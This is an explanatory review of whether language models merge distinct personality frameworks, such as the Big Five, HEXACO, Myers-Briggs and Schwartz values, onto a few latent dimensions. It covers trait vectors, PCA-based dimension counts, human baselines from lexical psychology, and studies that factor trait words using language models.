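# Do language models collapse distinct personality frameworks onto a few shared latent dimensions?

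## What would it mean for a model to collapse personality frameworks?

A personality framework is a scheme that describes people by a fixed set of traits, types or values. Psychologists have built many of them, and researchers now apply them to large language models (programs that write text by predicting one word or piece of a word after another). They use the frameworks both to measure how a model answers and to tell it what kind of person to speak as. In their review of this research, *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that studies use different frameworks, and often different questionnaires for the same framework. Whether a finding in one framework carries over to another depends in part on whether models treat the frameworks as distinct.

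A user might ask a model to answer some questions as an "INTJ", one of the sixteen Myers-Briggs types. In a fresh conversation, the user might ask for the same answers from a person high in openness and low in extraversion, two of the Big Five traits. INTJ stands for introversion, intuition, thinking and judging. Introversion looks like low extraversion, and intuition, which in Myers-Briggs means a preference for the abstract over the concrete, looks a good deal like openness. The two instructions may therefore put the model into the same internal state. They may also put it into different states, because thinking and judging describe someone detached and decisive, and the Big Five instruction specifies neither trait.

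### The frameworks

The Big Five scores people on five continuous traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists found them by looking for clusters among the adjectives people use to describe one another. A typical questionnaire item reads "I see myself as someone who is helpful and unselfish with others", and the respondent marks agreement from 1 to 5.

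HEXACO has six traits. Its main addition to the Big Five is honesty-humility, which runs from sincere and modest to deceitful and greedy. Its extraversion, conscientiousness and openness resemble those of the Big Five, but it divides agreeableness and emotionality (its rough counterpart to neuroticism) differently. For example, a quick temper counts towards neuroticism in the Big Five and towards low agreeableness in HEXACO.

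*The Dark Triad of personality* (Paulhus and Williams, 2002) describes three socially aversive traits: narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), Machiavellianism (a manipulative bent) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and thrill-seeking with little empathy or anxiety).

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into sixteen types using four either-or pairs. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, note that it lacks robust validity and that psychologists do not regard it as a scientific test. It still matters here because models learn from the web, where it is common. Ferretti, Greenberg and Nnaemeka (2024), in *How accurate are popular personality test frameworks at predicting life outcomes?*, counted more than 30 million search results for the MBTI and about 4 million for the Big Five.

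Schwartz's theory describes ten values, usually sorted into four larger groups: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. A trait is a tendency to behave in some way, whereas a value, in the definition that Ye and colleagues use, is an enduring belief about what is important and desirable. A person's values can differ from their traits, as with the many untidy people who value order.

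### Traits as vectors

A language model represents text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. An embedding is a single vector for a whole text, assigned so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. An activation is the vector a model computes at one of its layers, or successive stages of calculation, while it reads or writes a single token (a word or piece of a word). Embeddings are useful for judging whether two questionnaire items mean roughly the same thing, and activations for studying what happens in the model while it generates text as an INTJ. The usual measure of similarity for both is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

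To find a direction for a trait, researchers run the model on the same questions twice, once under an instruction to be, say, extraverted and once under an instruction to be introverted. They average the activations in each condition and subtract. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this trait vector as

v = h̄(positive pole) − h̄(negative pole)

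where h̄ is the mean activation over all the questions. Averaging washes out the particular questions, and subtraction removes whatever the two conditions share. What is left is the trait plus anything else that differs between the conditions. If the extraverted answers are also longer and more cheerful, then length and cheerfulness are in the vector too, and two trait vectors can resemble each other for reasons of that sort. A role vector is simpler: the mean activation while the model plays a given character.

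Steering means adding a multiple of such a vector to the activations while the model generates text. If the answers then shift as the trait would predict, the direction helps produce the behaviour. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) uses Big Five vectors both to detect traits and to control them.

### Counting dimensions

A few hundred role or trait vectors may each hold thousands of numbers and still differ from one another in only a few ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) checks for this. It subtracts the average vector from each one, finds the direction along which the results vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The variance along each direction is its eigenvalue, λ.

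Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measures with fewer, unobserved factors. If people who like parties also tend to talk to strangers and start conversations, one factor behind all three would account for the pattern. Factor analysis sets aside the variation unique to each measure, while principal component analysis (PCA) describes all the variation, including noise. Researchers can rotate the factors within the space they span without changing how well they fit the data, so two teams can agree on the space and still name different axes.

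Three numbers summarise a set of eigenvalues:

Share of variance explained by direction i: pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

Participation ratio: (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Effective rank: exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − … − pₙ ln pₙ)

For example, suppose three characters have the role vectors (3, 1), (−3, 1) and (0, −2). Their average is zero, so they need no centering. The squared first coordinates sum to 18 and the squared second coordinates to 6. The products of the two coordinates (3, −3 and 0) sum to zero, so the coordinates are already the principal directions, with eigenvalues 18 and 6. Dividing both eigenvalues by the number of vectors would not change the results below. The two directions account for 75% and 25% of the variance. The participation ratio is 24² / (18² + 6²) = 576/360 = 1.6, and the effective rank is exp(0.216 + 0.347), or about 1.75. Both measures would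 be 2 if the characters varied equally in the two directions, and 1 if they lay on a line.

Some papers compute the shares in the effective rank from the square roots of the eigenvalues, which gives 1.93 for the same three characters, so figures from papers with different conventions are not comparable. A small set of vectors also cannot show many dimensions in any model. Once PCA has subtracted the average, three vectors span at most two directions, and five Big Five vectors at most four. None of the three numbers depends on scale, so shrinking every vector to a tenth of its length would leave them unchanged.

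### Three claims under one word

"Collapse" can mean that a model represents scales from different frameworks in nearly the same way (framework overlap). It can mean that most of the variation among many persona or trait vectors lies along a few directions (low-dimensional geometry). It can also mean that simulated people differ from one another less, or in fewer ways, than real people do (loss of individual variation). Papers easily switch between these meanings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

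A model could merge every matching pair of traits from two frameworks and still keep several independent dimensions. For example, it could use one vector for both Big Five extraversion and Myers-Briggs extraversion, another for both openness and intuition, and so on, with a separate vector for neuroticism. If the five vectors were perpendicular and equally strong, the participation ratio would be 5, and the model's simulated people could still differ as widely as real ones.

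Scales from different frameworks can share a few dimensions without coinciding. Suppose one framework's two scales point north and east on a plane, and another's point north-east and south-east. Two dimensions hold all four scales, but each scale is at least 45 degrees from those of the other framework, a cosine of at most 0.71. HEXACO and the Big Five are related in roughly this way on agreeableness and emotionality. If real people's scores on the four scales also fill that plane, and just as widely, the model has lost no information about individuals.

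Individual variation can shrink even when a model keeps the frameworks distinct. Suppose a model represents every scale of every framework along its own direction, but when it answers as a thousand different people, its scores have half the human standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average). Every eigenvalue of the scores' covariance matrix is then a quarter of its human size. Because all the eigenvalues shrink by the same factor, the participation ratio and the effective rank stay the same, and a study that reported only those measures would miss the reduced variation.

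Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. To test for low-dimensional geometry, researchers need the eigenvalues of a varied set of vectors that far outnumber the dimensions in dispute. To test for loss of individual variation, they need to give the same questionnaire to real people and to simulations of them, then compare the spread on each scale and the correlations between scales.

Framework overlap is the hardest to establish, because two traits can correlate closely without being the same. Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021), in *Theoretical and empirical dissociations*, studied such a pair in people: low honesty-humility and the "Dark Factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own benefit at others' expense, along with beliefs that justify it. Across four studies with more than 2,500 participants, the two shared about 66% of their variance. But low honesty-humility helped to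 predict pretentiousness beyond what the Dark Factor could, and the Dark Factor helped to predict lack of empathy and distrustful beliefs beyond what low honesty-humility could. Horsten and colleagues compare the pair to foot length and body weight, which correlate at 0.82 in men but are different quantities. Similarly, a high cosine between two scales in a model makes overlap plausible, but a convincing case would also show that neither scale predicts anything the other doesn't and that steering along either one has the same effects.

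### Why the baseline has to be human

Personality frameworks overlap in people, so some overlap in a model is correct. In the classic study of the Myers-Briggs, *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator*, McCrae and Costa (1989) gave Myers-Briggs and Big Five questionnaires to 267 men and 201 women. They found no support for distinct types, but the four Myers-Briggs scales did measure aspects of four of the Big Five traits. *Top-Down Influence?* (2022), a study of chief executives' speech, quotes the main correlations between the scales and the traits. Squaring each correlation gives the proportion of variance that the scale and trait share.

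| Myers-Briggs pole | Big Five trait | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introversion | Extraversion | −0.74 | 55% |
| Intuition | Openness | 0.72 | 52% |
| Feeling | Agreeableness | 0.44 | 19% |
| Perceiving | Conscientiousness | −0.49 | 24% |

Neuroticism has no Myers-Briggs counterpart, as *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) points out. A model that gave the same answers for an INTJ as for a person high in openness and low in extraversion would be about half right on two letters (I and N) and would not account for the other two (T and J). For some purposes the difference hardly matters. Ferretti and colleagues gave 559 Americans a Big Five test and an MBTI-style test that the researchers had designed, then tried to predict about 40 life outcomes, such as exercise habits and number of close friends. Adding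 the MBTI-style scores to the Big Five did not improve the predictions.

Personality frameworks may correlate more strongly in what people write about them than in people's own questionnaire answers. *Top-Down Influence?* also examined a website where visitors vote on the Myers-Briggs type and Big Five traits of listed profiles. Across some 2,200 profiles, the votes reproduced the two strong correlations in the table and produced higher values for the two moderate ones. The paper attributes this to its larger sample, but a larger sample makes a correlation more precise, and there is no particular reason it would make it larger. It seems more likely that voters who know both systems translate one into the other. A model trained on such text could link the frameworks more closely than questionnaire data from real people would justify, and the excess would only show up in a comparison with that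 data.

Psychologists do not always agree on which personality traits are distinct in humans. Paulhus and Williams found correlations of 0.25 to 0.50 among the Dark Triad traits in 245 students and concluded that the three overlap but are distinct. A later meta-analysis, *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature*, questions whether they are distinct enough. A model that does not clearly separate narcissism from psychopathy may therefore be making an error, or it may be consistent with one side of this disagreement.

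The baseline for geometry also varies between samples. For k standardised scales, the participation ratio is k² / (k + 2Σr²), where r is the correlation between two scales and the sum runs over all pairs. If the Big Five were uncorrelated, the ratio would be 5. In the largest sample of *The Amsterdam Open MRI Collection*, 927 people, the strongest correlation is −0.43, between neuroticism and conscientiousness, and the ratio is about 4.3. In *Standardization of the NEO-PI-3 in the Greek general population*, which used a different questionnaire from the same family, agreeableness and conscientiousness correlate at 0.635 and several other pairs at around 0.5. The ratio there is about 2.9, although the Greek researchers still judged the five traits distinguishable. A ratio of 3 in simulated respondents would therefore look like severe collapse if the Amsterdam sample were the baseline, but would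 be normal by the Greek one.

The participation ratio of a model's trait vectors measures how directions vary across traits, so it should not be compared with the human figures of 4.3 and 2.9, which measure how scores vary across people. A fair comparison needs a human sample that resembles the people the model is simulating, with the same items scored in the same way for both.

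## How few dimensions do people's own personality descriptions have?

Psychologists have counted from one to seven broad dimensions in the ways people describe each other. They disagree partly because they have analysed different kinds of data, and partly because the usual methods leave the choice of number to the researcher.

Most of this work rests on the lexical hypothesis, the claim that people develop words for the personality differences they care about. If this is true, a dictionary can be used as a list of traits. In 1884 the statistician Francis Galton searched *Roget's Thesaurus* and estimated that it contained a thousand words for character. In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through a full English dictionary and listed 17,953 such words.

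Saucier and Srivastava (2012), in *What Makes a Good Structural Model of Personality?*, treat lists of personality words as only a starting point. A language may lack words for some scientifically important traits, and a single word may have several meanings. "Outgoing", for example, can mean that someone socialises a lot, feels comfortable around strangers, charms people or is easy to get to know.

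### From the dictionary to five factors

Rating people on 18,000 words is impractical, so every study begins by shortening the list. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell condensed about 4,500 of Allport and Odbert's words into 35 scales. Lewis Goldberg compiled a list of 1,710 adjectives in 1982, and in 1996 Gerard Saucier and Goldberg used 435 that raters had found familiar. Researchers have mostly made these cuts by their own judgment, dropping words that seemed redundant, ambiguous or too evaluative. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) cites evidence that such decisions can change which factors emerge.

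The 1996 study shows how ratings become factors. Its 583 respondents rated themselves, a peer or both on all 435 adjectives. The researchers then calculated the correlation for each of the 94,395 pairs of adjectives. "Kind" and "warm", for instance, will correlate if people who call someone kind usually call the same person warm. PCA reduces these correlations to components, the researcher decides how many to keep, and a rotation turns the axes so that each adjective belongs mainly to one of them.

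Cutler and Condon reran this analysis on the original data and reproduced the published result. The five components together explained 22.4% of the variance in the ratings. Before rotation, they individually explained about 7.1%, 5.8%, 4.1%, 2.9% and 2.2%. Rotation evened these shares out a little, lowering the largest to 6.0% and raising the smallest to 2.7%.

Those percentages give no clear reason to stop at five components. When Cutler and Condon kept only three, they got near copies of agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. Their similarities to the original factors were 0.99, 0.97 and 0.94, where 1 means identical. The choice between three and five therefore depends on whether emotional stability (the reverse of neuroticism) and intellect (close to openness) are worth keeping.

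The best argument for keeping five dimensions is that researchers who expected some other number kept finding five. *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, Goldberg's 1993 history of the field, gives several cases. Cattell maintained that his scales contained at least a dozen factors, but other psychologists who analysed them could replicate only five. Warren Norman thought that a fuller word list would reveal more, but later studies with fuller lists proved him wrong. John Digman believed in at least ten factors until 1978, when he was preparing some classic data sets for a class. He found that the results matched closely across studies when he rotated five factors but differed when he rotated six or more.

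The evidence since then is less consistent. According to Karl and Fischer (2026) in *Don't Pull Any Old Personality Taxonomy From the Shelf*, early analyses of the 1,710 adjectives suggested up to seven factors, although most researchers settled on five or six. The data came from only 310 students. In *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors*, Saucier and Goldberg compared studies in English and 12 other languages and found that the Big Five emerged more clearly in some languages than in others. Cutler and Condon list several later attempts that failed to recover the familiar factors, particularly outside Western cultures.

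Vocabulary also changes. Karl and Fischer asked 317 students for words they would use to describe people high or low on each Big Five trait, and compared the 671 most usable answers with 405 words from the older list. The two sets overlapped by about 20%, which suggests that the decades-old list misses many of the words young people now use to describe personality. The study couldn't have uncovered a sixth factor, because the students were working from definitions of the Big Five.

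A model's purpose matters too. Saucier and Srivastava set out eight criteria for a good model, including predictive power, stability over time, generality across cultures and a known causal basis. These criteria can conflict. Clinical questionnaires understandably devote a lot of space to neuroticism, given what clinicians treat, but in studies of everyday language it accounts for the second-smallest share of variance among the Big Five.

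### The rival counts

Psychologists who favour other numbers have often started from other kinds of evidence.

| Count | Dimensions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One | Socially undesirable to desirable | Correlations between Big Five scales |
| Two (Digman) | Agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism; extraversion and openness | Correlations between Big Five scales |
| Two (Rosenberg) | Social good–bad; intellectual good–bad | Judgments of which traits are similar |
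| Three (Peabody) | Evaluation; assertiveness; tight–loose | Inferences from one trait to another |
| Five | The Big Five | Ratings of people on adjectives |
| Six | HEXACO | Ratings of people on adjectives in several languages |

Dean Peabody, a social psychologist, wanted to separate what a trait word describes from whether it is a compliment. He put words in sets of four, such as "generous", "thrifty", "extravagant" and "stingy". Generous and extravagant people both spend freely, but only "generous" is praise. He asked whether a generous person was more likely to be thrifty (also praise, but the opposite behaviour) or extravagant (similar behaviour, but a criticism). Answers to questions like this gave him one evaluative dimension and two descriptive ones: assertiveness, and impulse control versus expressiveness. Goldberg at first preferred this model to the Big Five because every Big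 Five factor except extraversion mixes description heavily with evaluation.

In 1968 Seymour Rosenberg and colleagues also studied beliefs about traits, by mapping traits so that similar ones lay close together. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) describes the map's two axes as running from socially bad to socially good and from intellectually bad to intellectually good. Psychologists now usually call these axes warmth and competence. Geng and colleagues think this structure and the Big Five describe different levels of organisation. That seems right, because someone can sort acquaintances by how nice and how capable they are and still notice which of them are anxious.

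Digman found in 1997 that scores on Big Five questionnaires were correlated, and that the correlations grouped the five traits under two broader factors. Later researchers named these factors stability (agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism) and plasticity (extraversion and openness).

The correlations may arise because some questionnaire items measure two traits at once, as Michael Ashton, Kibeom Lee and colleagues argued in 2009. "Adventurous" reflects both extraversion and openness, so putting it in an extraversion scale makes that scale correlate with openness even if the underlying traits are independent. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, on his blog Replication Index, checked two questionnaires item by item and found few items that linked the traits in the way Digman's factors would require. The correlations between extraversion and openness were 0.13 and 0.18, no stronger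 than those between many other pairs of traits.

The argument for six factors is that honesty-humility recurs when researchers repeat the lexical exercise in other languages. *Recurrent Personality Dimensions* (Saucier, 2009) also made a case for a "Big Six" from studies that used broader selections of words. Karl and Fischer prefer five because the sixth factor tends to split off from a broad agreeableness factor, and a model with fewer factors is simpler. A special issue of the *European Journal of Personality* debated the question without resolving it, according to Schimmack's *A Big-5 Model of the Hexaco-100 Items* (Replication Index, 2020). Both sides can largely agree on the data but disagree about whether a distinction within agreeableness deserves its own top-level factor.

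### Is the evaluative factor part of personality?

People who describe themselves as kind also tend to describe themselves as diligent, calm, sociable and imaginative. Psychologists call the dimension behind this pattern the evaluative factor, or the general factor of personality. Proponents think the pattern arises because some people have more desirable personalities overall, while critics think it arises because some people rate themselves more flatteringly.

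Schimmack's figures give an idea of its size. In an online sample that answered a 100-item questionnaire, he estimated how strongly each Big Five scale reflected a single evaluative factor. The loadings ranged from 0.36 to 0.41 in absolute value, and only neuroticism's was negative. If two scales shared only that factor, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. For openness and agreeableness, the product is 0.40 × 0.41, or 0.16, and the observed correlation was 0.17. Seven of the ten pairs come within 0.04 of the predicted value. The largest exception is extraversion and agreeableness, which correlated at 0.27 instead of the predicted 0.15.

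Schimmack labels this factor "evaluative bias", but the calculation would come out the same if it were a real trait. Distinguishing bias from a real trait requires more than one rater per person. If some people really are better than average on everything, their ratings of their own diligence should correlate with their friends' ratings of their kindness. If they are only flattering themselves, their self-ratings will correlate with one another but not with their friends' ratings.

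Colin DeYoung ran an analysis of this kind in 2006 and found that the general factor was largely confined to individual raters. Several later data sets showed the same result. Schimmack thinks this settled the matter. He co-wrote the later study and has a stake in the outcome, but the multi-rater design is the right one, and proponents of a general trait need to explain why other people don't see it. The same evidence gave more support to Digman's two factors, since some of the correlations behind them did appear across raters.

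A more radical criticism applies to every factor in the table. In the 1960s and 1970s the anthropologists Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder argued that personality ratings suffer from "systematic distortion". A rater who knows that a colleague is organised, but can't remember whether she is punctual, may assume she is because the two words go together. The correlations between ratings would reflect what the words mean, or what people believe about traits, instead of how people behave.

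Goldberg's own data fit this worry well. Between about 1975 and 1985, he collected ratings of real people on trait adjectives and separately asked others how similar the adjectives were in meaning. He kept finding some version of the Big Five across these data sets. A believer in the lexical hypothesis would expect this, since language is supposed to have absorbed the real structure of personality, but D'Andrade and Shweder would also predict it.

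Saucier and Srivastava conclude that the evidence went against the strongest version of this criticism, and that trait descriptions largely correspond to real characteristics while also reflecting the perceiver's point of view. For example, Goldberg cites an early result in which scores on a factor called "strength of character", similar to conscientiousness, correlated at 0.43 with students' college grades. Nobody could have used the meanings of words to predict which students would get good grades.

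That result shows that scores on a factor carry real information about people, but not that the correlations between factors are accurate. Raters could judge diligence well and still exaggerate how often diligent people are kind. To detect the exaggeration, researchers would need to record behaviour as it happens and compare the correlations in that record with those in the ratings.

Averaging over many raters doesn't solve this problem. Geng and colleagues used a public data set of 77.4 million ratings of fictional characters to map how hundreds of traits correlate. When they randomly split the raters into two groups, the two groups' maps correlated at 0.998. Averaging cancels out any one person's favouritism towards a character, but not an assumption that all the raters share. The writers who created the characters may have shared it too. Geng and colleagues therefore treat the map as a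 record of shared impressions. A language model learns from text, so it could reproduce such impressions very well without being accurate about how traits combine in real people.

### How far frameworks overlap in people

McCrae and Costa's correlations between the Myers-Briggs scales and the Big Five hold up well, but they appear to describe only the men in the study. *Top-Down Influence?* gives the sample size for them as 267, which is the number of men.

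A later study, *Correlations between the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator and the Neo Personality Inventory Facets*, tested 161 women and 48 men. Among the women, introversion correlated at −0.68 with Big Five extraversion, intuition at 0.65 with openness, feeling at 0.39 with agreeableness and perceiving at −0.50 with conscientiousness. The men's correlations were somewhat different, but a sample of 48 is too small to support firm conclusions about the difference. As in the 1989 figures, extraversion and openness have the closest Myers-Briggs counterparts.

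HEXACO overlaps with the Big Five more thoroughly, as expected, since both were built from similar word lists. In *Using the Big Five Aspect Scales*, Ludeke, Bainbridge and colleagues combined four samples, totaling 1,586 people, and used a questionnaire that divides each Big Five trait into two narrower "aspects". Every HEXACO trait, including honesty-humility, correlated with at least one aspect at 0.51 or higher in absolute value. A correlation of 0.51 corresponds to 26% shared variance, so a trait at that minimum would still be far from a duplicate of the aspect.

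Traits and values overlap less. The first meta-analysis of the Big Five and Schwartz's ten values drew on studies from 13 countries. After correction for measurement error, agreeableness correlated at 0.61 with benevolence, and openness at 0.52 with self-direction. None of the other 48 correlations exceeded 0.5. Conscientiousness correlated most strongly with security (0.37), and extraversion with stimulation (0.36). Neuroticism had no reliable relationship with any value. Without the correction, the strongest correlation was 0.45, or about 20% shared variance. A model that inferred people's values from their Big Five scores alone would therefore often be wrong.

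The size of these correlations depends on the questionnaire. One common values survey asks people to rate abstract principles such as social power. Another describes a person ("She looks for adventures and likes to take risks") and asks respondents how similar they are to that person. The two surveys gave significantly different results for 29 of the 50 correlations. The correlations that researchers had predicted were usually stronger with the second survey, probably because some of its descriptions of people resemble trait descriptions. Switching between two Big Five questionnaires changed 30 of the 50 correlations.

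### What a few factors leave out

Five components explained 22.4% of the variance in ratings on the 435 adjectives. Some of the remaining variance is noise, since people use words inconsistently and ratings on a single adjective are unreliable, but some of it is information about the person.

Personality models predict less well when they drop even one broad factor. In *Is Personality 4, 5, or 6-Dimensional?*, from the website Clearer Thinking, several four-factor models predicted facts about people's lives substantially less well than the full Big Five. Turning Myers-Briggs-style scores into either-or types made the predictions even worse. In related work, Clearer Thinking found that the gap between the Myers-Briggs-style test and the Big Five narrowed once the Myers-Briggs-style scores were continuous and neuroticism was removed from the Big Five. Most of the disadvantage therefore came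 from forcing people into types and not measuring neuroticism.

Each broad factor is made up of narrower traits called facets. Two people can have the same conscientiousness score even if one is tidy and unambitious and the other works hard at a chaotic desk, but a facet-level questionnaire distinguishes them. Cutler and Condon note that current questionnaires divide the broad factors into 10 to 15 aspects or 24 to 30 facets. They add that because researchers derive these facets from the broad factors, the facets miss whatever the broad factors missed, such as humour. Interests and values are also largely left out.

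Some psychologists treat single questionnaire items as markers of very narrow traits called nuances. Single items do contain a good deal that the broad factors miss. In Schimmack's analysis of the 100-item questionnaire on Replication Index, the conscientiousness items loaded on their own factor at between 0.38 ("exacting in my work") and 0.68 ("love order and regularity") in absolute value. The squared loadings mean that the factor accounts for only 14% to 46% of the variation in people's answers to any one item.

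The remainder is a mixture of the evaluative factor, a tendency to agree with whatever an item says, random error and anything specific to the item. Adding the answers into a trait score averages out most of the specific part along with the error. One round of answers can't show how much of what disappears is nuance and how much is error. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people the same items again, or test whether individual items predict outcomes better than the trait scores do.

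## What structure do trait words have inside language models?

Goldberg found some version of the Big Five even in judgments of how similar trait words are in meaning, and language models make much larger comparisons of that kind possible. Researchers can extract a vector for every trait word in a dictionary, correlate the vectors and factor the correlations without recruiting any raters. They have found anywhere from one factor to ten, mainly because they have factored different things.

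### From a fill-in-the-blank sentence to factors

Cutler and Condon set the pattern in 2022. They used DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that learned to guess missing words in Wikipedia, books and web pages. They did not take its vector for each adjective directly. Instead they wrote a sentence that began "Those close to me say I have a", continued with two blanks, and ended "and kind personality", then swapped in each of the 435 adjectives from Saucier and Goldberg's 1996 study in place of "kind". Before DeBERTa guesses the word for a blank, it computes a vector of 1,024 numbers that encodes what would fit there. Cutler and Condon averaged the vectors for the two blanks. (A single blank would have biased the model towards short, common words.)

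Two adjectives get similar vectors if they fit alongside similar words. Cutler and Condon correlated every pair of adjectives across the 1,024 numbers in their vectors and ran PCA on the correlations. They had done the same with the human data, correlating adjectives across 899 sets of self-ratings and peer ratings.

The sentence also pushed DeBERTa towards the right sense of ambiguous words. Its nearest neighbours for "transparent" were "candid", "frank" and "truthful". In the human ratings they were "animated", "gossipy" and "meek", which suggests some raters didn't know what the word meant.

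The model's correlations were almost three times as strong as the raters', with an average size of 0.25 against 0.09. About 75% of the pairs had the same sign in both. Most of the disagreements involved human correlations too close to zero for the sign to matter, and only 4.5% of pairs had a statistically significant correlation in the ratings and the opposite sign in the model. The paper later restates this as 96% agreement among the significant pairs, which overstates the agreement because the 4.5% is a share of all pairs.

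To compare the components themselves, Cutler and Condon used Tucker's congruence coefficient. A component assigns each adjective a loading, and the coefficient for two components is

φ = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the loadings of adjective i on each. This is the cosine between the two lists of loadings. It equals 1 whenever one list is a positive multiple of the other, so the model's stronger correlations do not count against it. By the convention that Cutler and Condon followed, values above 0.95 mean that two components are identical, and values from 0.85 to 0.94 mean that they are fairly similar.

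The first three unrotated components had congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. Only the first meets the standard for fair similarity, but factors from different human studies often fall short of it too. Saucier reports an average congruence of about 0.75 between the factors from different lexical studies. Those factors were harder to match because they came from different languages, whereas DeBERTa and the raters worked with the same English words. When Cutler and Condon combined eight differently worded sentences, the three values rose to 0.93, 0.83 and 0.81.

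The adjectives that loaded highest on the first component were "amiable", "sincere" and "generous". The second ran from "impetuous" and "excitable" to "sedate" and "restrained", and the third from "exacting" and "decisive" to "lax" and "gullible". Cutler and Condon interpret these three components as versions of agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. The fourth mixed words about intellect ("philosophical", "complex") with words about emotion ("emotional", "melancholic"). Only seven of the 435 adjectives loaded mainly on the fifth.

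The first three components reappeared with three word lists, which were 83 adjectives from a learner's dictionary, Goldberg's 1,710 and almost 18,000 from Allport and Odbert. The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of list. Of the 18 models that Cutler and Condon tried, the largest recovered all three components, while some compressed models recovered only the first. A model trained to detect toxic comments produced a single factor. None of the 18 produced a separate component for neuroticism or intellect.

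Cutler and Condon think this weakens the case for counting those two traits among the broadest dimensions of personality. They argue partly that the fourth and fifth components were trivially small. Across the eight sentences, the first five components explained on average 20.0%, 12.6%, 9.3%, 5.4% and 4.5% of the variance, so the fourth and fifth were 58% and 48% as large as the third. In the human ratings the equivalent figures are 72% and 55%, so the drop in the model is only a little steeper. Their better argument is that the content of these two components changed from one sentence to another, with an average congruence of just 0.45.

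DeBERTa still related the neuroticism and intellect words to other adjectives quite sensibly, even though they did not define a component of their own, meaning one of the directions along which the whole list varied most. Cutler and Condon also checked, for each adjective, whether the model's correlations with all the other adjectives resembled the raters'. The average match was 0.69 for the ten most typical neuroticism words and 0.65 for the ten most typical intellect words, compared with 0.82 for agreeableness. "Fearful", for example, was close to "insecure", "cowardly" and "fretful", as expected.

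PCA components also don't necessarily reflect personality. When Cutler and Condon ran English and Spanish adjectives through a multilingual model together, the first component separated the two languages.

The models in the 2022 results are all tiny by current standards, and the larger and newer ones matched the human ratings best. A current model might therefore separate neuroticism and intellect more clearly.

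### One factor, three or five

In *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language* (2025), van der Linden, Cutler and colleagues used language models to look for a single factor in three sets of trait words from classic lexical studies. They found one that ran from socially undesirable to socially desirable traits. It correlated at 0.86 with the general factor in Saucier and Goldberg's ratings (74% shared variance) and persisted across different prompts and statistical methods.

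This is compatible with Cutler and Condon's three components. Their first component, before rotation, was about as large as the second and third combined. They called it affiliation, but "intelligent" loaded on it at 0.77, almost as strongly as "kind". It looks like a mixture of warmth and general approval, and probably points in much the same direction as the general factor. This would also help explain why neuroticism and intellect resembled the first component more than any other in all 18 models. If "anxious" is mostly a criticism and "bright" mostly a compliment, an evaluative component will account for much of what they have in common with other words.

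Rotation evens out the variance between components, so it affects whether a general factor appears. Researchers who want the Big Five rotate, which breaks up the evaluative direction, while those who want a general factor do not.

Critics blame self-flattery for the general factor in questionnaires, but it cannot be the direct cause here because a model filling in blanks has no self-image to protect. The result also doesn't support the idea that having a good personality is a real trait. People use compliments like "kind" and "diligent" in similar sentences, such as those in reference letters. That would be enough to bring the two words together in a model even if kind people were no more diligent than anyone else.

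*Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (Suh, Moon and colleagues, 2024) used a different design and found five factors. Suh and colleagues showed Meta's Llama 3.1 70B each of 208 personal stories, asked for one adjective to describe the author, and recorded the log probability of each of 100 adjectives as the answer. Common words tend to have higher probabilities whatever the story, and "introverted" averaged −5.7 while "unenvious" averaged −20.0. The researchers therefore subtracted each adjective's average, leaving only the variation between stories. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the same directions as PCA when the data are centred. The first five directions explained 74.3% of the variance, with a clear drop after the fifth.

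The five directions match the Big Five only loosely. The first separates "energetic" and "daring" from "quiet" and "reserved", as an extraversion factor should, but its highest loading is for "careless". The second, which Suh and colleagues identify with openness, has "anxious", "introverted" and "withdrawn" at one end and "daring", "energetic" and "creative" at the other. The stories provide better evidence for matching the directions to traits. Each story was labelled high or low on each trait, and the second direction predicted the openness label correctly 80% of the time, compared with at most 66% for any other trait.

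GPT-4 wrote each story to match an assigned set of high and low Big Five scores, which served as the story's label. The prompts covered all 32 combinations, so the stories already differed in five independent ways. The adjectives were also ones that Goldberg had selected as markers of the Big Five. The experiment shows that Llama can detect five traits in a story and connect them to the right words, but it is poor evidence that the model would arrive at five dimensions by itself. Stories written around the six HEXACO traits, with a suitable list of adjectives, might well have produced six dimensions.

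Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2025), in *Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations*, did not specify any traits when they had GPT-4 write biographies for 310 characters, whose occupations followed the 2021 census for England and Wales. GPT-4 then played each character and rated itself on a list of 1,710 adjectives. The self-ratings copied a 2004 study of 310 people that helped to establish HEXACO. Five components explained 19.5% of the variance, close to the 18.6% in the human study.

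A plot of the eigenvalues pointed to five factors, but Mercer and colleagues judged a ten-factor solution the most reliable because its Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a group of items measures the same thing, averaged 0.73. That choice is questionable because the average alpha may reflect scoring more than the number of factors. In the five-factor solution, alpha was 0.95 for one factor and −0.56 for another. A strongly negative alpha usually means that a scale contains opposites and one side has not been reverse-scored. The factor with −0.56 did contain opposites, such as "unbold" and "forceful", while the factors with high alphas consisted mostly of words from the same end of a trait.

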